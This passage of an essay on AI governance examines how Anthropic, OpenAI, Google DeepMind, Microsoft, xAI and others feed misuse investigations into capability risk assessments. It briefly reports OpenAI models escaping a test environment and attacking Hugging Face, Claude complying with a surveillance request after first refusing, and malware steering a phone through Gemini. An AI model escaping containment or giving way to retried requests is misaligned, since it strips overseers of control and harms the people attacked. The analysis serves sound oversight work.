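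In Version 3, in February 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do, and dropped its promise to keep its risk at an acceptable level regardless of competitors. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast the industry moved. It also found specific lists of controls too rigid for future models and asked for a strong written argument instead. The chief executive and the officer judge whether that argument is good enough.

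The advantage of this change is that a written argument can include misuse findings, such as what a customer in another country did with Claude, whereas a preset laboratory test cannot. The disadvantage is that no single finding requires a response. Under a fixed rule, someone could point to a failed test and ask why the company had done nothing. Now the two executives can weigh a troubling case against everything else and conclude, quite possibly correctly, that the argument still holds.

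In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and concluded that it rests on trust. He thought the regular Risk Reports still mattered, as did the points at which senior executives, the board or the trust could veto a big advance in capabilities. Version 3.4 requires the board and the trust to approve a Risk Report only when the marginal risk argument plays a major part, so the two executives hold most of that veto.

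After reading the August report, he wrote that he had been wrong to doubt the value of Risk Reports, because Anthropic had revealed alarming things that it did not have to disclose. He now takes such documents seriously but not literally. If a model is obviously dangerous but has not technically crossed a threshold, he expects Anthropic to act as though it has. He also expects the company to adjust a threshold if a model crosses it harmlessly, though he thinks it should be much slower to do this.

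If he is right about the first of these, Anthropic would respond to a sufficiently alarming misuse case even without a clause requiring it to. This is most plausible for a single dramatic case, which investigators would surely mention to their superiors. It is less plausible for a pattern spread over many unremarkable bans, because somebody would first have to notice the pattern.

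## Who is responsible at OpenAI?

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions about whether a model is safe enough to release. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), first determines whether the model has crossed a capability threshold and recommends what to do. A board committee can review the result. Version 2 of OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), set out this process in April 2025. The company announced a rewrite in August 2026 but does not appear to have published one by early December. The current text is fairly clear about who decides, but much less clear about who has to bring SAG evidence of misuse.

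### From test results to a decision

OpenAI tracks three areas of ability under the framework: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards during development too. "Severe harm" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

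Before a release, staff run automated tests on the model, compile the results into a Capabilities Report and send it to SAG. SAG can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by human experts or a laboratory study. A Safeguards Report describes how the release could cause severe harm, which protections address each route, how well they work and how much risk remains. SAG then recommends the release, asks for more evidence, or says what protections are missing.

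SAG's recommendations go to "OpenAI Leadership", which the company defines as the chief executive or a designee. Leadership can reject them or decide without SAG, which has no power to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints SAG's members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who settles the group's decisions. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review decisions and require reports, and the board may reverse decisions.

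One person makes the final decision at OpenAI, which avoids the risk of deadlock between two approvers that Anthropic faces. However, outsiders may not learn whom the chief executive designated in a particular case. The weakness is that the person whose plans SAG reviews also appoints its members.

### What evidence SAG receives

A Capabilities Report contains test results and "any noteworthy observations that should affect interpretation of the results". OpenAI's appendix on decision-making makes SAG responsible for reviewing "relevant reports and all other relevant materials". The threshold determination should reflect "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI gives the soundness of the test methods as an example of such evidence.

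A misuse case could fit under any of these phrases, but OpenAI does not say who must look for one. If investigators had banned a group of hackers last month for abusing an older model, the staff who compile the next model's Capabilities Report would have to hear about the case and realise that it affected how SAG should read the scores.

Evidence from customers has a more definite role in SAG's review of safeguards. OpenAI suggests judging protections partly by how many jailbreaks its monitoring found in earlier deployments, and by how well its human monitoring teams have detected and stopped abuse. Like Anthropic, then, OpenAI uses its investigators' work mainly to judge whether the protections hold. It also lists expanded investigation capacity among the safeguards.

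Misuse findings could also affect the threat models, which SAG reviews and approves. In a footnote, OpenAI calls past deployment experience "an important source of information about existing risks", then adds that some harms may need strong safeguards even if they have never happened. OpenAI doesn't say in the footnote who is responsible for collecting information from past deployments.

This gap is surprising because OpenAI expects its users to get more out of a model than its testers do. It treats any one round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on the abilities that real use and misuse may reveal. Its investigators are well placed to see where the tests fell short. OpenAI promises to watch for new ways to draw out a model's abilities and to reassess its tests as needed, but it doesn't mention asking the investigators.

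### Can misuse reopen a decision?

OpenAI makes one firm promise about evidence that emerges after a release. If it finds "reasonable evidence that our safeguards are not working as expected", it will check the information and "review the sufficiency of our safeguards". A working jailbreak that investigators find customers using would probably count as such evidence.

The promise does not cover the capability determination. Suppose, as in the Anthropic example, that untrained people using a released model get much further towards a weapon than its tests had suggested. If OpenAI had rated the model High and the users had got around a classifier, the company would have to review its safeguards. If it had rated the model below High, the rating itself would be wrong, and no clause would require SAG to reconsider it.

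The framework applies to new and updated deployments. It can apply again to an existing model if OpenAI changes the model's deployment conditions so much that the old reports no longer apply. The framework's examples include letting customers retrain the model, but not discovering something about how people already use it.

OpenAI has a fast track for rare cases in which a severe risk develops quickly, including "a change in our understanding of model safety that requires urgent response". In these cases, the company "can request" that SAG process a report urgently. An investigator could cite this clause, but OpenAI does not specify who may make the request or when someone must. Employees can also raise concerns about possible violations of the framework, but this is little help when a rating is wrong even though everyone followed the rules.

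OpenAI promises to document the reports SAG receives, along with SAG's decisions and reasoning. That should leave a record of any finding that reached SAG, but not of one that an investigator never sent to it.

### A stronger promise in the compliance document

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach, with some practices that go beyond the law. But the *Frontier Governance Framework* contains a stronger promise about reopening a judgement than the Preparedness Framework does.

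OpenAI lists monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents among its sources for risk assessments. It promises to carry out a new assessment and update the model's report as appropriate if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case for accepting a model's risks. Its examples include a serious incident and a materially greater risk from how the model is used. An alarming enough misuse finding could meet this test. The promise covers only models subject to the EU's AI Act.

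Every six months, OpenAI also decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. That check is less likely to catch misuse, because OpenAI won't consider an update necessary unless the model's capabilities have materially changed, and investigators often learn something new about a model that hasn't changed.

The compliance document covers more kinds of misuse than the Preparedness Framework. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, a far lower threshold than the Framework's. The document also covers harmful manipulation, including the influence operations that OpenAI's investigators regularly expose, but OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and has not defined risk levels for it.

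When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it must write down why, including foreseeable conditions under which its reasons may no longer hold. Recording these conditions could solve part of the hand-off problem. If the assessors wrote that they would reconsider if investigators found, say, five novices with working protocols for a pathogen, the investigators would know in advance which cases to send them. OpenAI gives no examples of the conditions it records.

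The compliance document makes two legal entities responsible for compliance, OpenAI OpCo LLC in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited in Europe. For more detail on how it governs deployments, OpenAI refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework, which has no rule about who passes misuse findings on.

### What the Preparedness team used to do

OpenAI used to assign this responsibility more clearly. In an update for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, it announced a team called Preparedness, whose work would include research and monitoring. In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework that December, OpenAI (2023) made the team responsible for evaluating, monitoring and forecasting risks, and for reporting the results regularly to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Each report would summarise the latest evidence and recommend changes.

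The team also had to keep a Scorecard of the current risk in each category, with and without safeguards. OpenAI named "tracking observed misuse" as one source of updates. The company also planned to watch for misuse that might reveal threats outside its existing categories. Persuasion was still one of those categories, so even a propaganda operation could affect a risk rating.

Under this plan, one team was to gather the evidence, maintain the rating and report regularly to the people who advised leadership, so a misuse finding would not have to wait for the next launch. OpenAI did not specify which cases its investigators had to give the team. The plan was also a beta document, which is weak evidence of what staff later did.

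In version 2, OpenAI replaced the Scorecard and the regular reports with the Capabilities and Safeguards Reports, which staff prepare for particular deployments. It also stopped naming the Preparedness team and wrote only that "our team" develops the tests. OpenAI explained that it was releasing models more often and needed testing that could keep up. The change makes sense for launches, but it removed the one scheduled occasion when someone had to tell SAG what customers had been doing.

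*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, praises the framework's more sensible structure. But it objects that the sections on safeguards do not specify how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and that the framework therefore "isn't much of a commitment".

### Who gathers the evidence now?

The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays an August 2026 Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The change came weeks after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to the Financial Times, senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI described the reorganization as streamlining. Dylan Scandinaro, who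 had run Preparedness since about February, moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself.

OpenAI disputed the Financial Times report on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web. The spokesperson said that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw the report.

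Despite the denial, both accounts describe specialists who are each responsible for one area. They differ on whether those specialists still form a team. In May, OpenAI listed a Head of Preparedness among the people who could propose changes to its compliance document. In its August statement, OpenAI mentioned only the specialists and Jain, and it has not said publicly whether anyone replaced Scandinaro.

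OpenAI removed the duty to gather evidence of misuse from the framework fifteen months before the reported break-up, so nobody formally inherited it. The three research leaders are the most likely to have taken over this work in practice, since their areas match the three that the framework tracks. All three report to Jain, who may also be the "safety organization leader" who works with SAG to oversee the framework under version 2. If so, she could tell investigators where to send their cases. OpenAI has not said publicly that she has done so, or that the research leaders must ask its Intelligence and Investigations team for findings.

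There is a good case for putting the analysts beside the engineers. The Next Web points out that a central team can collect warnings that nobody acts on. The new arrangement may get a faster response. A cyber specialist would probably recognise sooner than a generalist that a banned customer had found a new way to combine exploits, and could have colleagues test the next model for it that week.

But each specialist is responsible for only one area of risk. If a group used a coding agent to control laboratory equipment, the cyber lead and the biology lead could each reasonably assume that the other was handling the case. A general flaw in OpenAI's testing would be even harder to catch, because no single specialist would have an obvious reason to notice that users in every area were getting further than the tests had predicted.

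Specialists who sit in the teams that build the models may also lack independence, because they have to judge their colleagues' work. Answering to the head of safety should help, although The Next Web reports that OpenAI moved its safety organisation back into research in July, when Jain's predecessor, Johannes Heidecke, left.

Under version 2, SAG determined whether a model had reached a critical threshold, and leadership made the final decision. The Next Web therefore goes too far in arguing that a named team "owned" that determination under the old structure. The Preparedness team's distinctive job, in the beta version, was to keep the evidence in one place. Losing that function probably matters less for launches than for misuse, because somebody has to write a Capabilities Report before a launch however the company is organised, while nobody has a similar deadline for reviewing six months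 of banned accounts together.

OpenAI's later decisions fit this view. On 1 September it rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it had gathered more evidence and run more evaluations since its earlier assessment that Astra might reach that level. So OpenAI could still revise a rating after the reorganisation, but it did so for a model it was preparing to launch. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* describes another such rating in November, again at a launch.

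### The unfinished rewrite

On the day it denied disbanding the team, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the rewrite to models approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in a document that mostly dated to 2023. OpenAI's statement that day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, cited the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra.

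The safety measures OpenAI announced alongside the rewrite of its safety rules focus on models in development and respond to what its models did in its own test environments. They include stronger monitoring, which requires about 20% more computing, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A misuse investigator would not learn from these measures whom to contact.

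In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. It did not do so, since it applied the April 2025 framework to Astra.

Around the start of December, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed common standards for the industry. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The proposal is directed at competitors and governments and does not change OpenAI's own chain of responsibility.

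### "May be reviewed"

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) gives a newer account of the company's process. A model goes through three stages: research in closed environments, use by OpenAI's employees, and release to outsiders. It needs a safety review to advance to each new stage. At each stage, OpenAI evaluates whether the protections are sufficient, and these judgments "may be reviewed" with SAG and overseen by the SSC.

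Because OpenAI wrote "may" rather than "must", it meets its commitment whether SAG reviews every determination or none. An investigator who thinks SAG should see a case cannot cite a rule that requires it. If the wording were "must", a determination that SAG never saw would be a breach that an employee could report or an auditor could find.

Version 2 is firmer than the blog post. It makes SAG responsible for reviewing the reports on each covered deployment, and SAG's recommendations "will" go to leadership. The blog post probably does not override that. Its wording may be softer only because OpenAI now makes determinations at three stages and a group of senior people can't examine every one. If so, someone must choose which determinations SAG sees, and OpenAI does not say who chooses or by what criterion.

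Most misuse by customers happens after release, when the model has already passed its last required safety review. It then gets another review only if someone chooses to request one or another rule requires it, such as the promise to review failing safeguards.

### How safety cases change who supplies evidence

OpenAI lists safety cases among its new processes. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about whether the risk from an activity is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", since AI developers cannot yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI is working on a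 framework to codify the practice.

Under the Preparedness Framework, evaluators send their results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which decides whether they show a dangerous level of ability. With a safety case, the people who want to continue must argue that continuing is safe, and missing evidence weakens their argument. In industries that already use safety cases, the operator usually writes the case and a regulator decides whether to accept it.

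OpenAI has not yet said who will write its safety cases or who can reject them. If the researchers running the training write them, much of the evidence will come from the people who know the model best and have the most to gain from continuing, so a sceptical reviewer is essential. SAG could review them, and OpenAI has also agreed to give four outside evaluators access to some of its internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

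OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents, so incident investigators supply evidence for the risk assessment. Misuse investigators have no equivalent role, which is understandable because the guidelines are about training, when a model does not yet have customers. OpenAI could apply the same method to models already on sale. Whoever wrote the case for keeping a model available would then have to explain why the misuse found so far did not undermine it, which would require asking the misuse investigators.

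## How do Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI divide the work?

Google and Microsoft both accept that evidence from after a model's release can bear on its risk, but neither says in its frontier safety framework which staff must supply that evidence. Google doesn't name the people who judge the risk, while Microsoft assigns that judgment to the executives who run its AI governance programme. The work is also split in ways that matter less at Anthropic or OpenAI. Google's threat investigators work outside its AI laboratory, Microsoft and Amazon sell other developers' models as well as their own, and Meta has released models that anyone can download and run without Meta seeing how they are used.

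### Google's two assessments

Google's current rules are in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026. Its main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, mark abilities that could lead to severe harm. Version 3.1 added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for significant but not severe harm. The misuse thresholds cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

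Google's investigators can compare an influence operation with the company's manipulation threshold, while Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework offer nothing to compare it with. The threshold fits most propaganda poorly because Google wrote it for models that change people's beliefs and behaviour in direct conversation. The dating-app personas that Anthropic found would fit it better than a batch of AI-written posts would. Google also calls the threshold exploratory.

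Before a model's first release outside the company, Google tests its inherent risk, meaning the harm the model could contribute to without safeguards. If the model is below every threshold, Google treats the risk as acceptable. If it has reached one, staff assess the residual risk with safeguards in place, and "the appropriate governance function" must accept that risk before a release.

The second stage, the residual risk assessment, applies only to models that have reached a threshold. Google DeepMind lists how often people have tried to misuse models at that level as one factor assessors could consider, and more attempts would call for stronger safeguards. If investigators found novices getting dangerous help from a model that Google had rated below the biological threshold, there would be no residual risk assessment to correct, so someone would have to reopen the inherent risk assessment.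 Google says it also reviews monitoring evidence for models below a threshold, "as appropriate", but it expects that evidence to improve its tools, training, policies and response efforts.

After a release, Google "may" update its residual risk assessments and safeguards based on monitoring results. It may also update the safety case that it requires for models at a Critical Capability Level. Staff must submit any material update to a safety case to the governance function, but if they review a safety case and decide not to change it, they don't have to tell anyone or record why.

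Google promises periodic risk assessments for misalignment but not for misuse. The misalignment assessments cover the remaining risk once a model is stealthy and aware enough of its situation that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control.

### Who is the "governance function"?

In the framework's one short paragraph on governance, Google says that responsibilities are clearly defined "across all levels of the organization" and that escalation procedures exist. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a post by a staff member at the research centre GovAI, welcomes the new thresholds but calls this section thin. It points out that Google doesn't say who makes which decisions, how escalation works, who can block a deployment or what happens when teams disagree.

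Google's *Progress Report* (2026) says that DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, so the forum is the most likely candidate for the governance function, although the framework does not name it. Google also has an AGI Futures Council, which includes senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The council makes recommendations on the long-term opportunities and risks of artificial general intelligence.

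DeepMind had two more councils in the spring of 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. The Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and vice-president for responsibility Helen King, evaluated research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, worked on extreme risks from powerful future systems.

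In its public descriptions, Google doesn't give any of these four bodies the job of reconsidering a released model's rating when investigators find misuse. An investigator could argue for taking a worrying case to any of them. The Launch Review forum has the clearest power to decide, but its work is about launches. The AGI Safety Council is closest in subject, but its stated concern is with future systems rather than models customers already use.

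### Does Google Threat Intelligence Group feed the risk assessment?

Google Threat Intelligence Group publishes its findings through Google Cloud and works outside DeepMind. The framework doesn't mention the group, so the public evidence of a link comes mainly from the group's own reports.

In one case, malware from an attacker the group calls FROZENLAKE queried a language model during a live operation. Google disabled the attacker's assets, and DeepMind used the group's insights to strengthen the classifiers and the model. This shows that findings reach DeepMind and that people there act on them, but the action described was a safeguard fix. The account doesn't indicate whether anyone also reconsidered how much models help attackers.

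In February 2026, Google credited both organisations with finding a rise in distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Google treats this as theft of intellectual property, which its framework doesn't cover.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes an Android backdoor called PROMPTSPY, which sends a description of what is on a victim's screen to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's lighter models. The model returns instructions for where to tap or swipe, so the malware can operate the phone without a person directing each step. Google disabled the assets behind PROMPTSPY.

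Google's framework covers frontier models, which it defines as models whose general abilities approach or exceed those of its other models. A light model would probably not qualify, though Google says it may check weaker models too. So attackers got a useful tool from the kind of model that assessors have least reason to examine. The case is far less severe than the harms the framework addresses, but it is some evidence against assuming that the most capable models are the ones to watch.

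Google Threat Intelligence Group sometimes makes judgements that an assessor could use almost directly. After finding people from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia using Gemini for influence operations, it made a judgement about uplift, concluding that none of these attempts had produced breakthrough capabilities. But it also wrote that it had not found the resulting content in circulation, so it had little evidence of how well the content worked on real audiences. An assessor who saw only the conclusion might be too reassured by it.

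### A responsibility team on the move

In 2024 Google moved its Responsible AI researchers into DeepMind to bring them closer to where it builds its models. It also moved other teams into its central trust and safety organisation. Google's *Building for our AI future* presented both changes as creating clearer responsibility at every level.

Two years later, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that a team of about 90 people who work on AI responsibility would move the other way, from DeepMind to the global affairs organisation, in early September. Some inside the company worried that the team would lose independence and become less able to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds that they feared losing access.

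Having reviewers who don't answer to the people trying to launch a model has some merit. But global affairs also handles lobbying, so it has its own interest in how dangerous Google's models appear to governments. Access is probably the more immediate problem for misuse findings, because a team outside the laboratory may have to ask for test results on unreleased models.

DeepMind's leadership changed around the same time. According to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was to run the unit and report to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. DeepMind's description of its councils predates both changes, so some of its names and reporting lines may be out of date.

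### Microsoft's executive officers

Microsoft is more specific about who decides. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which has the same title as OpenAI's compliance document, the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision on deployment. The people recommending deployment must argue to them, among other things, that safeguards have reduced the model's risk to low or medium. The officers must also judge whether those people made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do and to reduce the risks. On that basis, an officer could reject a recommendation that left out relevant misuse its writers knew about.

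Microsoft first tests models on benchmarks of general abilities such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. If a model shows frontier abilities on these, staff assess it more deeply and rate its dangerous capabilities as low, medium, high or critical.

The ratings describe what kind of person could do what with the model's help, as a good case file does. In cybersecurity, for example, a model rates high if it gives someone of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks, perhaps by developing complex malware. An investigator who caught a beginner doing that could compare the evidence almost directly with the threshold.

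Microsoft lists abuse monitoring among its safety mitigations, much as Anthropic does with threat intelligence. It promises that after a serious incident it will investigate, report to regulators and affected customers as appropriate, and conduct reviews that lead to changes in policy and practice. It doesn't mention changing the model's rating. Incident monitoring also helps Microsoft identify new kinds of risk for its framework to track, so on paper incidents are more clearly linked to adding a risk category than to correcting an existing model's rating.

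Microsoft repeats the benchmark check at least every six months. Models that score poorly don't go on to the deeper assessment, and a misuse case would not affect the scores unless the testers copied the attackers' methods. Microsoft promises to repeat the deeper assessment if there are "material changes to the deployed model's risk profile". An investigator could reasonably argue that a serious misuse finding is such a change, but Microsoft's examples are about fine-tuning (further training of an existing model).

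The table compares what Google and Microsoft have written on five points.

| Question | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on risk? | An unnamed "appropriate governance function"; separately, the Launch Review forum approves releases | Executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates |
| Who supplies evidence after release? | Monitoring is a source, but the responsible team is not stated | Monitoring and reports from staff, customers and outsiders are sources, but the responsible team is not stated |
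| Are misuse findings a named input? | Yes, as a factor assessors could consider in judging residual risk | Only indirectly, through incident monitoring that helps identify new risks |
| What triggers a reassessment? | A new version with materially greater capabilities; monitoring "may" lead to an update | A six-monthly benchmark check; a material change in a released model's risk profile |
| Who above the decision-maker is told? | Not stated for individual assessments | Not stated for individual decisions; internal audit and the board oversee the framework |

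Neither company clearly requires a reassessment when investigators learn something new about a model that has not changed. Microsoft's internal auditors are independent and could in principle check whether findings reach the assessors, but that would be easier if Microsoft had written down who must pass on which findings.

### Release documents at xAI

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, assesses much the same kinds of misuse as Google. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, in line with the company's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. These capability tests are separate from its measurements of how the model behaves, which cover malicious use and loss of control.

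The separation would help people decide what to do with a misuse finding. If Grok helped a criminal with a request it should have refused, the finding belongs with the behaviour tests. If the criminal got further than the capability tests had suggested they could, it belongs with the capability assessment, even if a classifier now blocks that kind of misuse. Some findings would belong with both.

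Grok 4.20 can also work as several agents. The Yemeni weapons group that Anthropic investigated divided its work among copies of Claude. If xAI found a similar case, it would have reason to check whether its capability tests had covered Grok working as several agents. But xAI writes each system card for a particular model, so anything it discovered later might not appear until the next card, as might also happen at Anthropic.

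### When the model belongs to a partner

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. If Microsoft's abuse monitoring catches a customer using one of these models to write malware, staff at OpenAI may need to update their risk assessment.

Microsoft's framework covers other developers' models only when Microsoft has changed them considerably. Microsoft runs its benchmark check on a model if it fine-tunes it using more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If it does not know how much computing went into a partner's model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A partner's model that Microsoft hosts unchanged does not reach the threshold and would ordinarily come under the company's broader AI governance programme.

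That programme is changing. *Microsoft tightens AI governance as agentic risks rise* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Microsoft has reorganised its internal standard around the layers of its technology, including models, platform services and applications. Clear owners for each layer should make faults within that layer easier to fix. Misuse of a hosted model involves at least two layers, because the staff who run the platform may notice the misuse, while the finding is about the model.

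Under its framework, Microsoft shares information about models with "downstream actors", the people who build products on them. The framework includes no matching promise to send misuse findings to the models' developers, though Microsoft's contracts with its partners may well require this. Without such a requirement, a company that hosts another developer's model may withhold findings to protect its customer's privacy, or because the developer is also a competitor.

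Amazon has a similar problem, since its Bedrock service offers Anthropic's Claude as well as Amazon's own Nova models. Either Amazon's or Anthropic's assessors could be responsible for a finding of misuse on Bedrock, depending on which model the customer chose. If the customer used both, each developer might see only half of the operation and consider it minor.

The developer can address this when it negotiates with hosts. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who already checks that major contracts are consistent with the company's policy, could ask for a clause requiring hosts to report serious misuse within a few days. These reports would be valuable because hosts whose terms let them examine what customers do can see the same people using several developers' models and compare how much each model helps them.

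### When anyone can download the model

Meta released its Llama models with open weights, so people can download them and run them on their own computers. Meta cannot read what these users ask, close their accounts or take back copies they already have. Users can also remove the safeguards, a danger that Google DeepMind gives as a reason for protecting the weights of its most capable models.

Most misuse findings about such a model must therefore come from outsiders, such as security companies, police, researchers and the firms that host copies of it. They often see only the end product. This was true of the AI-assisted zero-day exploit that Google announced in May. Google Threat Intelligence Group inferred AI's role from the code, which was full of textbook-style explanations and contained an invented severity score. The investigators did not think Gemini was involved, but they did not identify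 the model that was. If the criminals ran that model on their own machines, its developer would have had no logs to check.

Even when misuse is well documented, a developer can do little to fix the safeguards on copies of a model already in circulation. It can change its tests and threat models, and decide whether to release the next model in the same way. A corrected assessment of the old model is still worth publishing, because hosts and governments need to know what people can already do with it. The developer won't get evidence of misuse from a monitoring system, so it has to assign someone to look for it.

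Findings about open models also affect other developers' assessments. Microsoft measures how much a model adds to the tools people already have, including open-weight models. Google considers whether other public models are as capable and less well protected, since its own release then probably adds little risk. If investigators showed that a downloadable model gave novices real help with a weapon, its developer would have reason to raise its estimate of that model's risk. Google and Microsoft could cite the same finding as a reason to lower their estimates of what their own models add.

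## How can account bans and investigations become evidence about a capability threshold?

A correct and well-documented ban can still be useless to a risk assessor, because the investigator only has to show that the user broke a rule. To apply a capability threshold, the assessor has to judge whether a model gives a whole class of people a serious new ability to cause severe harm.

A model can help someone a great deal with misuse without the case bearing on any capability threshold, as an example from Mali in Anthropic's September threat report shows. A single subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, used Claude to do most of the engineering on a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, which monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards. Claude's help was substantial by the measures Anthropic's investigators apply to hacking (speed, scale and depth), but none of Anthropic's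 thresholds concerns surveillance.

In biology, which has thresholds, the test is whether the model supplies expertise that novices, or a well-funded team without a top specialist, would otherwise lack, so speed, scale and depth are the wrong measures even there. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons assumes a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, a pool of perhaps hundreds of top specialists, and weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A virologist who uses a model to draft a grant application in an hour saves a lot of time but may not gain any expertise.

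Changing a threshold's wording also changes which cases count as evidence that a model has crossed it. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" a team developing such weapons, and now covers only those that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's models may give significant uplift without meeting the new wording. Mowshowitz thinks replacing experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that path. An investigation showing that Claude sped up a weapons team's work could have been strong evidence under the old wording but nearly irrelevant under the new one.

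### From a case file to a memo

None of the frameworks described so far explains how to turn a case file into evidence about a threshold. The wording of the thresholds implies six steps, and no single team is qualified to do all of them.

An investigator and the threat model's author should first choose the relevant cases together, because the investigator knows what is in the files and the author knows which assumptions the assessment depends on. They should select cases by what the user was trying to do and how much training the user had. The rule the user broke is a poor guide. For example, Anthropic banned the toxin researchers for evading its regional restrictions, a rule unrelated to toxins. The selection should also include novices who tried hard and failed, or the assessor will see only the successes.

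The next step is to establish what the model contributed. Investigators are good at reconstructing who asked for what and when, but they usually can't tell whether a technical answer was right, and a confident wrong answer can look like uplift to anyone outside the field. So a subject specialist, such as a virologist for a virus case, also has to read the exchanges and separate what the model supplied from what the user already knew.

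What the user could have done without the model is harder to estimate, because nobody observed it. According to an essay by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, the internet is full of contradictory information and offers no help when an experiment goes wrong. A good enough model could pick out the reliable information, supply practical knowledge that people rarely write down, and help in real time. An exchange in which Claude helped a user fix a failed experiment would therefore matter more than one in which it summarised a textbook. Specialists who run uplift trials are best placed to estimate what the user could have done alone, because they can give the same task to people with similar training and no model.

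The answer also depends on what "without the model" means. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares its models with a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. The platform in the chikungunya case used a competitor's model for questions that Claude would refuse. Claude may have added little to what the platform's customers could get elsewhere in 2026, but the policy's baseline rules out that comparison. An assessor who made it anyway could dismiss a case that the threshold was meant to cover.

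Engineers who run the safeguards then need to record which model the person used, through which product, and which protections were on. This helps the assessor decide whether the case is evidence about the model's ability or about a failed safeguard. In one Chinese surveillance operation in the September report, Claude refused a request and then gave in when the user tried again. In a linked operation, it complied over many sessions without any intervention. Both are at least safeguard failures. The record also keeps the assessor from applying a conclusion about one model to another. Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, none of the September cases involved Claude Fable or the Mythos models. That may be because the safeguards on those models work, because fewer people can use them, or because investigators missed something.

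The staff who build the detection tools should state what those tools would have missed, such as traffic the company does not store or work a user split among several accounts. A separate group should test their answer. Testers can pose as malicious users and count how many of their accounts the company catches, though this measures only the methods the testers thought of.

Finally, someone writes a memo setting out the evidence and which assumption in the current risk assessment the case calls into question, and asks the assessor to accept or reject the challenge in writing. Anthropic already does something similar with test results. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 has a section on how the biological results "affect or change analysis" from the latest Risk Report. A misuse memo could address the same question. Whoever writes it should understand both investigations and threat models.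 Anthropic seems to have such people, since its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, co-wrote a study of banned accounts that appeared on the Frontier Red Team's blog.

If the assessor rejects the memo, the written reasons show the investigators what was missing, so that the next memo can be better.

### Five biological cases

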